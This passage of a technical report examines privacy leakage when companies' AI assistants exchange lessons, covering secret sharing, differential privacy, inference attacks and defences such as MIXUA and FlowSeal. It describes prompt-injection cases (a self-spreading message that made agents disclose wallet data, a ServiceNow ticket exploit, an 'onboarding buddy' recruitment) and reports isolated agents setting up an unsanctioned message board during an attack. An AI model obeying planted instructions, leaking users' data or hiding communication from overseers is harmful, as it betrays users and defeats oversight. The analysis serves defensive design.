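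| Who holds the ten shares | Shares needed | Chance that corrupt holders can open the record |
|---|---|---|
| Ten operators, one each | 3 | 1.2% |
| One operator, all ten | 3 | 5% |
| Two operators, five each | 3 | 9.8% |
| Two operators, five each | 6 | 0.25% |

Dividing the shares between two operators is worse than giving them all to one, because either of the two can then open the record alone. Raising the threshold to six fixes this by requiring both, but then the record is permanently lost if either operator loses its shares.

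The threat model should therefore count operators rather than instances. This also applies to the algorithm by Tassa and colleagues. If one company runs six of ten agents, it already has a majority without persuading anyone else to collude.

### What makes holders fail together

The figure of 1.2 per cent also assumes that each holder is corrupted independently of the others. If there is an additional 2 per cent chance of an event that corrupts all ten at once, such as a flaw in software they share, the risk rises to about 3.1 per cent. Recruiting more holders can't bring it below 2 per cent.

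Fake identities are the simplest way to break the assumption. Microsoft Research's attacker created its three agents using only the platform's standard registration, so ten listed members may all belong to one operator. The exchange should admit only companies with verified identities, and give each company one share or one vote however many instances it runs.

Copies of one model can fail together even if their operators are honest and have never met. If all ten companies ran their assistants on Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, an attack that worked on one assistant would probably work on most of the others. A single message may be enough. Microsoft Research sent one agent a message that asked it to fetch its user's private wallet data, send the data back, and forward the instructions to another agent of its choice. All six agents in the test group received the message and disclosed the data. The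 message kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, until the agents hit limits on how much they could do. Using different models for different shares would help against weaknesses specific to one model, but probably less against a general willingness to obey other agents.

Planted text can also turn honest agents into accomplices. In 2025 Aaron Costello, then head of security research at the security company AppOmni, tested this on Now Assist, a set of agents from the business software company ServiceNow:

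1. Costello created a user who could open support tickets but couldn't read anyone else's.
2. As this user he opened a ticket. Its description told any agent reading it to copy the contents of another, confidential ticket into this one, and to find other agents that could help if it couldn't do so itself.
3. An administrator asked an agent to categorise the new ticket. This agent could only read and summarise tickets, so the software found a more powerful agent that could edit records.
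4. The agents worked with the administrator's access rights, not those of the user who had written the ticket. They copied the confidential text into the new ticket, where its author could read it.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. By default, the agents in such a deployment belonged to the same team and could discover each other. According to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, ServiceNow replied that the system was working "as designed". It updated its documentation and e-mailed customers about the risk, but left the feature on by default. The account is Costello's own, and AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, but ServiceNow didn't dispute the behaviour in its reply.

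Each of these agents did the kind of work it was built for and none was corrupt in the sense of the 5 per cent, so a count of corrupt agents would have been zero. The system failed to separate an agent that reads outsiders' text from one with access to confidential records. AppOmni recommends putting such agents in separate teams and having a person approve powerful actions. For A, this means the instance that reads lessons from B and C shouldn't be able to call one that can open the payroll database. This separation limits the damage, but planted text could still misdirect the instance that reads it.

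An attacker can recruit an honest peer in the same way. In another of Microsoft Research's tests, the attacker told one agent that it was a second agent's "onboarding buddy" and should report back on that agent's setup. The first agent wrote its own friendly questions and, within five messages, collected a user's medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact. The victim saw no trace of the attacker. B could similarly receive a harmless-looking question from A that originated with someone else.

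Finally, instances may communicate through channels that their operators never provided. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board before and during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the agents had turned a shared service for installing software into the message board.

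If A and C store their files with the same cloud service or install software from the same server, their assistants may be able to leave each other messages there. The map of channels should include every service that two instances can both write to, even if neither company uses it for the exchange. If the operators can't close or monitor such a channel, they should assume that the instances can pool what they know.

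## Inference from repeated interaction

A single peer that keeps its notes for a year learns more than it would from any one exchange, just as peers that compare notes learn more than each would alone. B's assistant may receive a hundred messages from A, none of which reveals much by itself, but a note from March may explain a question in June. B can make these connections without another peer's help, and A can't see it happening.

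### How small leaks add up

A's question about round-the-clock payments raised B's estimate of the probability that A is building a daily-pay product from 1 to about 17 per cent. Suppose A later asks how to group thousands of small transfers, and then how to handle banks that close at weekends. If each question is again 20 times more likely if A is building such a product, B multiplies the odds by 20 each time. The odds rise from 20/99 to 400/99 (a probability of about 80 per cent) and then to 8,000/99 (about 99 per cent).

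B may multiply only if the clues are independent. All three questions could come from one unusual client of A's. The later ones would then add little, and multiplying would make B far too confident.

Anonymity can weaken in a similar way. Suppose the exchange has grown to 1,024 companies, and B asks for help with version 3 once a week under a codename. An observer can't see who is asking, but it can see which companies are active each week, and that is about half of them. Each week it rules out the companies that were inactive when the question came. B is never ruled out, but about half of the other remaining companies are, so after ten weeks about one other company remains besides B. This works only if the observer knows that the same company asked all ten questions, which a reused codename reveals.

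Repeated queries also weaken the protection that random noise provides. Suppose A adds a fresh random error, typically 10,000 either way, each time somebody asks for its load figure of 50,000. One answer is of little use to the testing firm. But independent errors tend to cancel out, and the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. Averaging 100 answers reduces it to 1,000, which is precise enough to suggest the combined customers of A and its rival.

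### Preferences that show in an agent's choices

The companies know that these facts are secret. An assistant also remembers things about its user that nobody has marked as secret. Suppose B's engineer looks after her father during the day, and her assistant has noted that she prefers to work late. Whenever A's assistant suggests a joint test, her assistant picks a time after 9 p.m. It never mentions her father, but a few such choices reveal her routine.

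*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) presented an attack called UMPeek that exploits such choices. The agents in the study keep a *user model*, a condensed record of the user's preferences and habits that outsiders can't read. The attacker is someone the agent is meant to deal with, such as a service provider, and may send only ordinary requests. When a request leaves a choice open, UMPeek treats what the agent chooses as possible evidence of a preference. It then chooses further tasks to distinguish between the competing explanations, and reports a preference only if the agent's behaviour supports it and never contradicts it. In one test, a request for lesser-known places in Iceland produced suggestions that suited photographers, and UMPeek correctly concluded that the user liked travel photography.

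| Test | UMPeek | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering facts about the user, up to 16 follow-up requests (F1) | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Predicting the agent's behaviour on new tasks (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Recovering facts on three commercial memory services, three requests in total (F1) | 0.50 | 0.18 |

The sixfold lead in the first row is partly due to the methods chosen for comparison. Five of the seven methods extract stored text or plant instructions, and here the attacker had no access to stored text. Comparing UMPeek with a version that uses a fixed list of requests is more informative. Both sent about 15 follow-up requests, but on a balanced sample the full version scored 0.65 and the fixed-list version scored 0.28. The text of the first reply alone revealed almost nothing, so a review of single messages would have missed most of this leakage.

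The commercial services came from Google, Amazon and Mem0, and the users were invented. Li and colleagues tested 20 facts per service, all of which the service was confirmed to have stored, so the scores don't show how much of a user's whole history is at risk. On Google's service, the margins of error also overlapped with those of other methods. The personal assistant OpenClaw had kept only 28 of 206 facts, so the other 178 were safe, at least from this attack. In all 25 cases that Li and colleagues then tested, OpenClaw's first reply contained a choice that matched the stored fact.

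An agent's choice of web pages can have the same effect. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) reconstructed user profiles from such choices with an F1 score of 0.80. The score fell to 0.39 when agents fetched material without regard to the user and selected from it locally.

Li and colleagues tried three defences against UMPeek. PrivacyChecker checks whether a reply is appropriate to disclose. The theory-of-mind defence from Patil and colleagues' study evaluates how the recipient could use the reply. Stateful Counterfactual Exposure Control compares each choice with the one the agent would have made without knowing the user, and withholds choices once the total difference becomes too large.

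| Defence | Recovery by UMPeek (average F1) | Task scores on the four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| PrivacyChecker | 0.32 | 0.66, 0.27, 0.12, 0.10 |
| Theory of mind | 0.44 | 0.68, 0.24, 0.39, 0.40 |
| Stateful Counterfactual | 0.19 | 0.48, 0.16, 0.36, 0.29 |

The counterfactual defence leaked the least information, but its task scores were 9 to 34 per cent below those of the theory-of-mind defence. No setting both stopped the recovery and kept the agent as useful as it was without a defence. This trade-off is hard to avoid, because the choices that reveal a preference are often the ones that make the assistant helpful. If the engineer's assistant ignored her hours, it would hide her routine but book tests that she can't attend.

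Surprisingly, the defence worked almost as well when it kept no record of earlier requests. Most of its effect came from the comparison with an impersonal choice. The size of the reductions is less certain because the reported figures are hard to reconcile. Li and colleagues put recovery at about 65 per cent of the undefended level under PrivacyChecker and about 90 per cent under theory of mind, which implies an undefended score near 0.49, but UMPeek scored 0.65 on the balanced sample.

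### Differential privacy

Unlike a defence that judges one reply at a time, differential privacy limits how much all the replies together can reveal. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, illustrates the problem with an employer that pays for health care and can see how many of its employees receive prenatal care. Nobody can be identified from the count alone, but if it goes up on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess that she is pregnant.

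Differential privacy requires the published result to be almost equally likely with or without her data. Murtagh and Vadhan (2015), in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, call two databases neighbours if they differ in at most one row. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D₀ and D₁ and every set of results S,

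Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] + δ

If δ is 0, no result can be more than e^ε times as likely in one case as in the other. At ε = 0.1, this limit on the likelihood ratio is about 1.105, so one answer could raise B's suspicion from 1 per cent to only about 1.1 per cent. The term δ allows for rare failures, and Steinke suggests keeping it to one in a million or less.

The limit from the first section, TV(P₀, P₁) ≤ ε, doesn't cap the likelihood ratio, as A's question about payments showed. Steinke considers total variation distance a poor measure for much the same reason.

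*Composition* is the rule for adding up the privacy loss from several answers. Likelihood ratios multiply, as they did for B's three clues, so the exponents add. A hundred exchanges with a loss of 0.1 each have a total loss of 10, so the ratio could be as high as e¹⁰, or about 22,000. That is enough to raise a suspicion from 1 per cent to over 99 per cent.

The sum is exact only in the worst case, where the random errors in all 100 answers happen to fall the same way. If the designers accept a small δ, they can ignore such coincidences. According to the *advanced composition theorem*, which Murtagh and Vadhan quote, k exchanges cost at most

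ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

With k = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = one in a million, this gives 5.26 + 1.05, or about 6.3. A refined formula in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) lowers the total to about 5.8. With fewer than 35 exchanges at these settings, plain addition gives a lower total than the first formula. Even a privacy loss of 6.3 could raise B's confidence from 1 per cent to about 85 per cent.

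These totals hold even if the peer chooses each question after seeing the previous answers, as UMPeek does. They also hold whatever the peer already knows. A limit on mutual information lacks this property, which is why the chain of agents studied by Asif and Mohammadi Amiri could leak more than the sum of what each agent leaks individually.

### Randomised offers in a negotiation

Rani (July 2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, applied differential privacy to behaviour rather than to a database. In the study, an agent bargains with a private limit, such as the most its user will pay, and its offers can reveal that limit. For example, an agent that offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950 probably has a limit of about $3,000.

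Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations with limits between $2,000 and $8,000. Three models, trained on earlier negotiations, estimated each limit from the offers. An estimate counted as correct if it was within $300 of the limit (5 per cent of the range). Always guessing the middle of the range would be correct about 10 per cent of the time. The defence added random noise to each offer.

| Measure | Plain offers | Randomised offers |
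|---|---|---|
| Limits inferred correctly | 81.7–83.3% | 32.5–40.2% |
| Negotiations that reached agreement | 97.0% | 90.4% |
| Final price as a share of the limit | 89.0% | 90.8% |

Negotiations also took about 43 per cent longer. The study counts the higher final price as a small gain, but a buyer would prefer to pay less.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. The noise shrinks each round and reaches zero in the last one, when the planned offer equals the private limit. Rani calculates the privacy loss in a round by dividing the secret's largest possible effect by the amount of noise, so the loss in the last round would be infinite. In the three-round experiments, Rani therefore kept the noise at 0.05 or above. With the largest possible effect set at 1, the loss in the last round is still 20. The other two rounds add at least 4 each, because the noise never exceeds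 0.25. A total of 28 allows a likelihood ratio of more than a trillion. Rani acknowledges that the total may be large and also relies on the measured results.

Clipping also leaks the user's private limit. To avoid offering more than the user can pay, the agent reduces any offer above the limit to exactly the limit. In the last round the planned offer already equals the limit, so the noise pushes about half of these offers over it, and once clipped they reveal the limit to the dollar. Rani's proof avoids this leak by assuming a public ceiling, but the experiments clipped offers at the private limit.

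The measured drop in correct guesses depends on which model is guessing. The three models had trained only on plain offers, so they had never seen randomised ones. Rani also tested a neural network that adapted to the noise. It guessed correctly 34.1 per cent of the time, compared with 32.5 per cent for the ordinary network, and Rani concludes that the defence withstands adaptive attackers. But the random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, reached 40.2 per cent without adapting. A fairer test would retrain the random forest on randomised offers, but the study doesn't report one.

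All these observers only watched. A counterparty could choose its offers to reveal the limit, or compare several negotiations by the same agent. If A negotiated ten contracts with the same limit, the noise would begin to average out.

### A message, a user or an operator

The guidelines of the US standards agency NIST, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), deal with how to judge such claims. According to Captain Compliance's *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, they treat the unit of protection as critical to a meaningful guarantee, along with ε and δ. In a database the unit is often one person's row. In an exchange the operators have to choose it:

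| Unit | What the guarantee hides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Any one message | A single account of B's outage |
| User | Everything that comes from one user | The engineer's working hours |
| Operator | Everything that one company contributes | B's version, A's takeover plan |

Protecting each message separately isn't enough to protect B's version if 40 of B's messages depend on it. A privacy loss limit of 0.1 per message adds up to 4 across all 40, which allows a likelihood ratio of up to about 55. To protect the hospital, the unit of protection has to cover everything about it, including what C writes.

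Protecting a whole operator takes a lot of noise. If the companies published the total hours they lost to the library's faults, with ε = 1 and each company's figure capped at 100 hours, the standard method would typically add about 141 hours of noise. The true total for A, B and C was 57 hours, so the published figure would be worthless. With 1,000 companies and a total of 19,000 hours, the same noise would change the result by less than 1 per cent. Differential privacy suits statistics about many participants much better than messages from one.

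Free text also fits the definition badly because no one can add numerical noise to a sentence or list in advance every sentence that depends on the takeover. A language model's ordinary randomness is no substitute for calibrated noise. If A's assistant would use some phrase only when A is planning a takeover, the likelihood ratio for that phrase is infinite, however much the rest of the message varies.

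Methods that do give a guarantee avoid the problem by starting from known values. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) protects numbers such as laboratory results. It assumes that another component has already found every sensitive number, but a lesson doesn't come with a list of the sensitive information in it.

### Limiting what a peer can collect

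A can protect a number it has identified from averaging by adding noise once and repeating the same answer. Anshumaan and colleagues do this in their system, RootGuard. When they instead added fresh noise to every answer, the attacker's error fell from 21.8 to 6.2 per cent with 16 questions, whereas with RootGuard it didn't change.

If A adds noise to a figure once and gets 43,000, A should give that number to both B and C, because two independently noisy copies would double the privacy loss. Anything computed from that number, such as the number of users per server, adds no further loss. The same approach can work for text if A's assistant stores its answer and recognises reworded versions of the question. But the answer has to change when the facts do, and the date of the change may reveal something. For example, when B's answer about version 3 changes, its peers can guess that B has upgraded.

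A budget limits different questions as well as repeated ones. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that an agent has to account for a whole session rather than each query, which they consider an open problem. Lin and colleagues show how strict this accounting must be in a design for transferring what an agent has learned about its user. They fix the number of private calls in advance and count every one, including retries and empty results. In their example, 32 calls at 0.025 each add up to 0.8, and choosing among the results and later reads use more of the budget. The system stops at the cap and fills any gaps with a public default. For the analysis, they also pad the record of calls to a fixed length so that its length reveals nothing.

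A privacy budget that refills every month doesn't limit the total privacy loss for a permanent secret. A budget of 1 a month allows a total loss of 12 over a year. The budget should therefore cover the secret's whole lifetime and reset only when the secret changes.

B could give each peer its own budget, say ten answers at 0.1, for a total of 1. But if one attacker joins under ten names, it gets 100 answers and the total rises to 10. Honest peers that pool their answers have the same effect. B can prevent this by setting a single budget for all questions about its version, whoever asks. One peer could then use up the whole budget and leave C without help. Verified identities make per-peer budgets more reliable, though they can't prevent pooling.

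B may also want to hide its identity when it asks questions. If it uses a new, unlinkable name for each question, its peers can't easily combine what they learn about B. But they also can't enforce a budget, because a hundred questions from B look like one question each from a hundred companies. They can't exclude a member that posts false lessons either, since it can return under another name.

One compromise is to give every verified company ten one-use tokens a month that prove membership without showing whose they are. This limits the number of questions and keeps them unlinkable. The companies would still need a way to identify a cheat, such as the encrypted record that takes three of them to open, but any three could misuse it. Repeating an exact answer can also undo the anonymity. If A reports exactly 43,127 users under two names, anyone can link the names, so A should round its figure.

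Batching slows the elimination of candidates. In the example with 1,024 companies, suppose the exchange releases questions every five weeks instead of weekly, and the observer can see only who was active at some point in that period. If activity varies independently from week to week, about 97 per cent of companies are active in each period. After ten weeks the observer has seen two rounds, and about 960 innocent candidates remain instead of one. However, B might wait five weeks for an answer, which is too long if its shop is offline. Batching also doesn't reduce what the content of the questions reveals to any peer that can link them.

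When the budget runs out, B has to stop answering questions that depend on the secret. Stopping prevents new clues but doesn't erase what peers have already stored. If B stops in the week it upgrades, its peers can work out why, so B should fix the end date in advance and keep to it even if it upgrades early.

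## Choosing protections and testing them

A privacy budget limits what peers can collect about B, and B uses up less of it if it shares its knowledge in a less revealing form. The companies can choose between four:

| Form | What peers receive | Interests it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| No exchange | Nothing | None, unless the assistants take the same questions to a public search engine or forum |
| Aggregate over many contributors | A total or an average, such as the hours lost to faults | Little about any one company if many contribute, a good deal if only three do |
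| Distilled lesson | The symptom, the cause and the fix | Possession, the author and its contacts, telling details such as A's load figure, traces of a user's habits |
| Raw text | The log, transcript or settings file behind the lesson | All of these, plus passwords, system prompts and the records of third parties |

The choice can differ for each piece of knowledge. B can prepare its upgrade without any exchange, the total of lost hours can wait until more companies contribute, and C can describe its logging method in a distilled lesson. Raw text helps a peer check a fix and notice details the author overlooked. Between companies, these benefits rarely justify the exposure, since a peer can ask for a missing detail.

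That leaves the distilled lesson for most useful knowledge, so the operators need to know how much private information survives distillation.

### What survives distillation

A model that distils a long history extracts regularities, which can include a person's habits. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Agents Learn to Be You* using *persona skills*, which summarise someone's past conversations so that another agent can assist or imitate that person. Their benchmark, AntiSkillBench, has 50 invented users with 50 short conversations each, about everyday requests, calculations and designing software tools. They distilled the conversations in three ways and took three measurements. A judge model counted how many facts and traits from the user's profile each skill contained, an agent equipped with the skill answered direct questions about the user, and the researchers checked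 how often that agent used the user's characteristic expressions.

The user's communication style and personality came through strongly in the skills and also showed in what the agents wrote, across all three agent models and all three distillation methods. Removing private details from the conversations, or disguising them in the finished skill, mainly suppressed surface features of the user's style and left much of their background and personality exposed. Distillation also combines hints scattered across many conversations, so a skill can reveal more than any one of them.

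A lesson about timeouts should reveal much less than a persona skill, which is supposed to capture the person. The researchers also had a model write the users' questions so that both topic and phrasing reflected the profile. But B's assistant might distil a skill for handling outages from months of work with one engineer, and that skill could include the engineer's late hours and turns of phrase. Keeping the original conversations on B's own machines wouldn't prevent this because, as Lin and colleagues point out, local storage doesn't limit disclosure once distilled summaries enter a shared collection of skills.

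ShareMem, the design by Hu and colleagues that shares procedures and keeps preferences local, tries to keep personal details out of shared entries by instructing the model that writes them to replace personal values with placeholders. For example, an entry might contain "check the user's naming convention" instead of the convention itself, and the receiving agent then looks up its own user's convention. The software fixes whose preferences an agent can look up, so an agent can't request another user's.

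Hu and colleagues compared ShareMem with a memory that each user keeps private. On a web-browsing test, sharing increased the proportion of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model. It raised average success on a test of personal errands by 1.3 to 2.5 points, and the score on a coding test by 0.2 to 2.9 points out of 100. They also tried a version that retrieved other users' preferences as hints. It scored lower on average than ShareMem with all four models on both tests that involved preferences, so keeping preferences private seems to reduce usefulness little or not at all.

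These main experiments measured task success, not how often personal values leaked. Leaks are possible because the placeholders depend on a model following an instruction. The results support ShareMem as a way to share useful experience, but A, B and C would still have to test its privacy themselves.

### Deciding who may read each lesson

Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *Who Remembers What?*, did measure leakage. Their memory system, MIXUA, gives every entry one of four audiences, which they call scopes:

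- *pair*: one user working with one agent
- *user*: one user with any agent
- *agent*: any user of one agent
- *global*: everyone

Here an agent is a particular combination of a model and the software that runs it. A quirk in how one agent calls tools belongs in the agent scope, and a fault in a public software library belongs in the global scope.

Each entry *e* has a set of readers that it could help, G(*e*), and a set that may see it without exposing its source, D(*e*). Its actual audience must lie within both:

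Aud(*e*) ⊆ G(*e*) ∩ D(*e*)

For example, A's fix could help anyone who runs version 4, including the testing firm. If the entry includes the load figure, the testing firm is outside the second set, so it may not receive the entry. Leaving out the figure makes the second set larger, so the fix can be shared more widely.

MIXUA applies the rule in four steps:

1. A model called the splitter reads the record of a finished task and separates what is reusable from what is protected, meaning what is true of this user rather than of the task.
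2. One writer receives only the reusable part and chooses a scope for each lesson. A separate writer receives only the protected part.
3. The software labels each entry according to the part it came from. It stores protected entries only in the memory of the user they came from, whatever the writer would prefer.
4. In some versions, a reviewer rereads the whole memory after each round, widens or narrows the audience of entries, and merges duplicates. It can't move a protected entry into a shared scope.

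The researchers tested this with five invented users and seven agents on coding, spreadsheet and similar tasks. Users stated preferences, such as a file name and a date format, only in the first of three rounds. The gains below are percentage-point differences in the share of tasks passed in the later rounds, compared with having no memory. "Strangers' tasks" are tasks that only a different user working with a different agent had tried before.

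| Memory | Gain | Gain on strangers' tasks | Preferences followed later | Probes that found a preference in another user's memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private to each pair | 4.3 | 1.6 | 80% | Not applicable |
| One global memory, reusable material only | 11.5 | 8.9 | 11% | 0.4% |
| One global memory, all material | 13.2 | 12.6 | 15% | 5.5% |
| MIXUA, four versions | 12.8–16.3 | 10.7–13.9 | 80–90% | 0.9–4.8% |

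Most of the benefit therefore came from sharing across users, and MIXUA added personalisation. MIXUA's advantage over a single global memory may not last in a large exchange. With 100 users, MIXUA gained 5.8 points and the global memory gained 7.3, although that test ran only once and the difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers also planted private facts in files the agents might come across while working, such as a half-completed loan application. These facts turned up where they didn't belong in at most 0.02 per cent of probes. Three of the four versions had no violations in about 18,000 probes each, and the fourth had four.

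Preferences leaked far more often, partly because the agents had more contact with them. Every first-round task stated the preferences, but agents using MIXUA opened a planted file in only 11 to 26 per cent of attempts. The version with four violations was the one whose agents opened planted files least often, in 11 per cent of attempts. If its probes were spread evenly over the attempts, about 2,000 of them concerned attempts in which the agent had opened a planted file, and the four violations were 0.2 per cent of those probes.

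Preferences are also harder to recognise as private than obviously personal details such as passport numbers. "End the file with the date" reads like advice about the task, so the splitter can easily put it in the reusable part. Some matches may be coincidences, since two of the five users wanted no lists in their documents.

The low figure for private facts also depends on how the researchers decided what was private. They treated nine identity details, such as name and address, as private for everyone. For 14 other kinds of information, such as health and political views, they gave each invented user the answers of a real person in a 2014 survey by the Pew Research Center. One user considered one of the 14 private, and another considered 12 of them private. The splitter wasn't given these answers, but it could do well by withholding everything personal, because the test didn't penalise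 it for withholding facts that a user was happy to share. The result is good evidence that MIXUA keeps personal facts out of shared memory, but not that it learns what each person wants to hide.

Nobody asked a company what it considers private. The splitter has instructions to keep error messages and version numbers in the reusable part, which is sensible for most technical lessons but would publish B's secret. MIXUA can make a lesson available to one user or to everyone, but not to a group in between, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't store a lesson only for A's staff. A, B and C would need to add a company scope and replace the splitter's general definition of privacy with their own list of protected interests.

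They could also keep the writer of protected material inside each company and send only reusable material to the common memory. This resembles the second row of the table, where 0.4 per cent of probes found a preference. Wang and colleagues don't consider this figure comparable with the others, because the memory in that row never received the protected material. For companies that keep secrets from each other, withholding that material is worth losing a few points of performance.

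### An instruction can fail without being disobeyed

In MIXUA, a model identifies which entries are protected, and software restricts where those entries can go. Many defences instead rely on the model for both tasks by instructing it what to keep secret.

Zhang and Yang (2025), in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, searched for the best instruction of this kind. In their simulation, one agent holds sensitive information about a person, and another tries to get it through e-mail, messages or shared documents. A language model uses transcripts of earlier attempts to rewrite the attacker's instructions. Several searches run in parallel, and when one finds a better attack, the others build on it. The model then rewrites the defender's instructions to stop the new attacks, and the cycle repeats.

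| Stage | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Original attack and defence | 3.4% |
| Attack adapts | 76.0% |
| Defence adapts | 2.5% |
| Attack adapts again | 42.2% |
| Defence adapts again | 7.1% |

A score of 100 per cent would mean the defender revealed everything in its first action, because later leaks count for less. Attackers began with direct requests and progressed to forged consent and impersonation. The last defence in the table required the defender to check the sender's identity, ask the person concerned for consent, and wait for an answer from that person's own account.

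Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, found a way around this procedure. It starts when somebody requests information, so they designed three attacks that don't look like requests:

- The attacker shares a document with an empty section and invites the agent to contribute its notes.
- The attacker lists true and false statements about the person and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. Whatever remains is true.
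- The attacker asks by e-mail for a one-word reply, "completed", while a shared page asks for the details.

Against the strict procedure, these attacks extracted 52.2, 75.6 and 43.8 per cent of the protected items, compared with 1.9 and 3.0 per cent for two of the attacks from Zhang and Yang's search. The agent broke its rules because it hadn't noticed that they applied. A could attack B in the same way by posting a list of the library's quirks and asking each peer to cross out those it can't reproduce. The quirks that B left would point to version 3. The collaborative defence, in which agents vote on each question, has the same weakness, because at least one voter has to recognise the question as sensitive.

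### Checking every message outside the model

*Information flow control* puts the check where the model can't skip it. Software attaches labels to data, follows them into anything derived from that data, and controls where labelled material may go. FlowSeal, the system that Shim and colleagues built, would work like this for A's lesson:

1. A registers its load-test report as protected and lists who may receive it.
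2. When the assistant reads the report, the software records that the assistant now holds protected material. If the assistant combines two protected records in a summary, a recipient needs permission for both.
3. Whenever the assistant tries to send or write something, code outside the model intercepts the action and checks the destination. It lets text through to trusted recipients and stops anything addressed to banned ones.
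4. For everyone else, a separate model compares the proposed text with the protected records. It can answer only "safe" or "blocked", and it never sees the conversation in which an attacker might have misled the assistant.

The three attacks now extracted 0.5, 2.3 and 2.2 per cent of the items. The assistant completed 72.4 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9 per cent under the simplest instruction and 44.7 per cent under the strict procedure. Each run took about 37 per cent longer than with no defence.

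The whole system still depends on a model's judgement at the last step. When Shim and colleagues replaced the separate model with a rule that blocked every unfamiliar recipient, the shared-document attack obtained only 1.3 per cent of the items, but the assistant completed none of the harmless tasks. A rule that let everything through leaked 24.9 per cent. Their proof that protected data can't reach the wrong recipient doesn't cover cases where the checker wrongly answers "safe".

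FlowSeal also blocked a lot of legitimate sharing. When the person concerned was willing to consent, the information reached its recipient in 32.7 per cent of cases, compared with 61 to 86 per cent under the other defences in that test. The agent often did not ask for consent. A, B and C could reduce this problem by approving recipients for routine kinds of lesson in advance, as the recipient-based sanitiser does.

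The low leakage rates call for some caution because the researchers designed their attacks to defeat instructions, not FlowSeal. They expect an attacker could split one fact into several harmless-looking pieces and get each past the checker. They also excluded prompt injection, which is a serious omission for an assistant that reads lessons from strangers. Even so, enforcement outside the model looks clearly better than an instruction alone. An attacker can defeat an instruction just by keeping the assistant from recognising the situation, whereas FlowSeal still runs its check when the assistant is completely fooled.

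It makes sense for A to use code to control whether a check happens and who may receive what, and to use a model only to judge what a text reveals. A doesn't need a model to check for passwords if it keeps them out of the assistant's context. The checker also needs information about what recipients already know. It can trace "50,000 users" to a protected report, but without the sizes of A and its rival it can't determine why the figure matters.

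### Planting facts and letting attackers adapt

The companies can only measure leakage if they know what to look for, so a test starts with invented secrets. They set up copies of their assistants and plant a fictitious client, fake passwords and made-up patient records in the places where real ones would be. The fakes have to look genuine, so Wang and colleagues avoided example addresses and phone numbers starting with 555, which a capable agent would recognize as signs of a test. They also gave each user unique identifying details so that they could trace any match to one owner.

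Searching for planted facts detects direct disclosure but not inference. To test whether B can infer the planned takeover, A needs two versions of its environment, one with the plan and one without. Everything that follows from the plan must also differ, including the load that A tests. If both versions used 50,000 users, the test would miss the clue that reveals the plan.

The testers then run the same exchange many times in each version and give a strong model everything the observer would receive. For the testing firm, this includes the customer numbers of both companies. The model tries to identify which version produced the messages. If it is right 55 per cent of the time, the total variation distance between the two sets of messages is at least 0.1. This is only a lower limit on the leakage, because a better observer might be right more often. The testers should also read the runs in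 which the model was most confident, because an average can hide a rare message that reveals everything.

Attackers must be free to adapt during the test. Zhang and Yang measured leakage of 2.5 per cent after the first improved defence, but a further search for attacks raised it to 42.2 per cent. The testers should show the attacking model the transcripts and the defence, let it revise its approach over many rounds, and report the result of its best attack. Human testers should take part too, since human researchers thought of attacking the strict procedure with a shared document.

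The search for planted facts has to include the internal channels: messages between agents, memory entries, tool arguments and logs. Wang and colleagues checked the material they passed to the writers, the stored memory and the entries that other users' agents received. In one run, an agent opened a planted passport form and copied the holder's name, birth date and address into its working record. The splitter then kept all of these details out of the memory. Checking only the memory would have missed them, even though they were already in the working record, which A's log-monitoring firm might be able to read.

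A test result is valid only for the system tested. The instruction that reduced leakage to 2.5 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini left it at 29.3 per cent for the smaller GPT-4.1-nano against the same attacks. These models are old, but there is no reason to expect newer ones to be interchangeable. The companies should repeat the test whenever one of them changes its model, instructions or memory software. They should also repeat it when a peer joins or starts using another firm's agents, because the new observer may know something that makes an old lesson revealing.

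### What 300 clean tests can show

Suppose the companies run 300 independent probes and find no leak. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this result is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent. So the result supports only the claim that the rate is below about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A useful approximation for this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of probes. If the three companies send 30 messages a day, a rate of 1 per cent would mean a leak every three or four days. Showing that leaks happen less than about once a month would take 3,000 clean probes.

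The probes also have to be independent. Asking about the same ten lessons 30 times each provides much less evidence than testing 300 different lessons. The 18,000 probes for each version of MIXUA involved only five users and often the same planted details, so they provide less evidence than 18,000 independent probes would. When attackers adapt their methods, the limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, however many times the test is repeated.

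A detector's misses count as silence, which makes a system look safer than it is. If the detector recognises a share *d* of the leaks, the upper limit becomes

3 / (300 × *d*)

RECONS, the recipient-based sanitiser, missed 55.7 per cent of the information that was sensitive only in context. If a leak detector missed the same share, 300 probes with no detected leaks would support an upper limit on the leak rate of only about 2.3 per cent.

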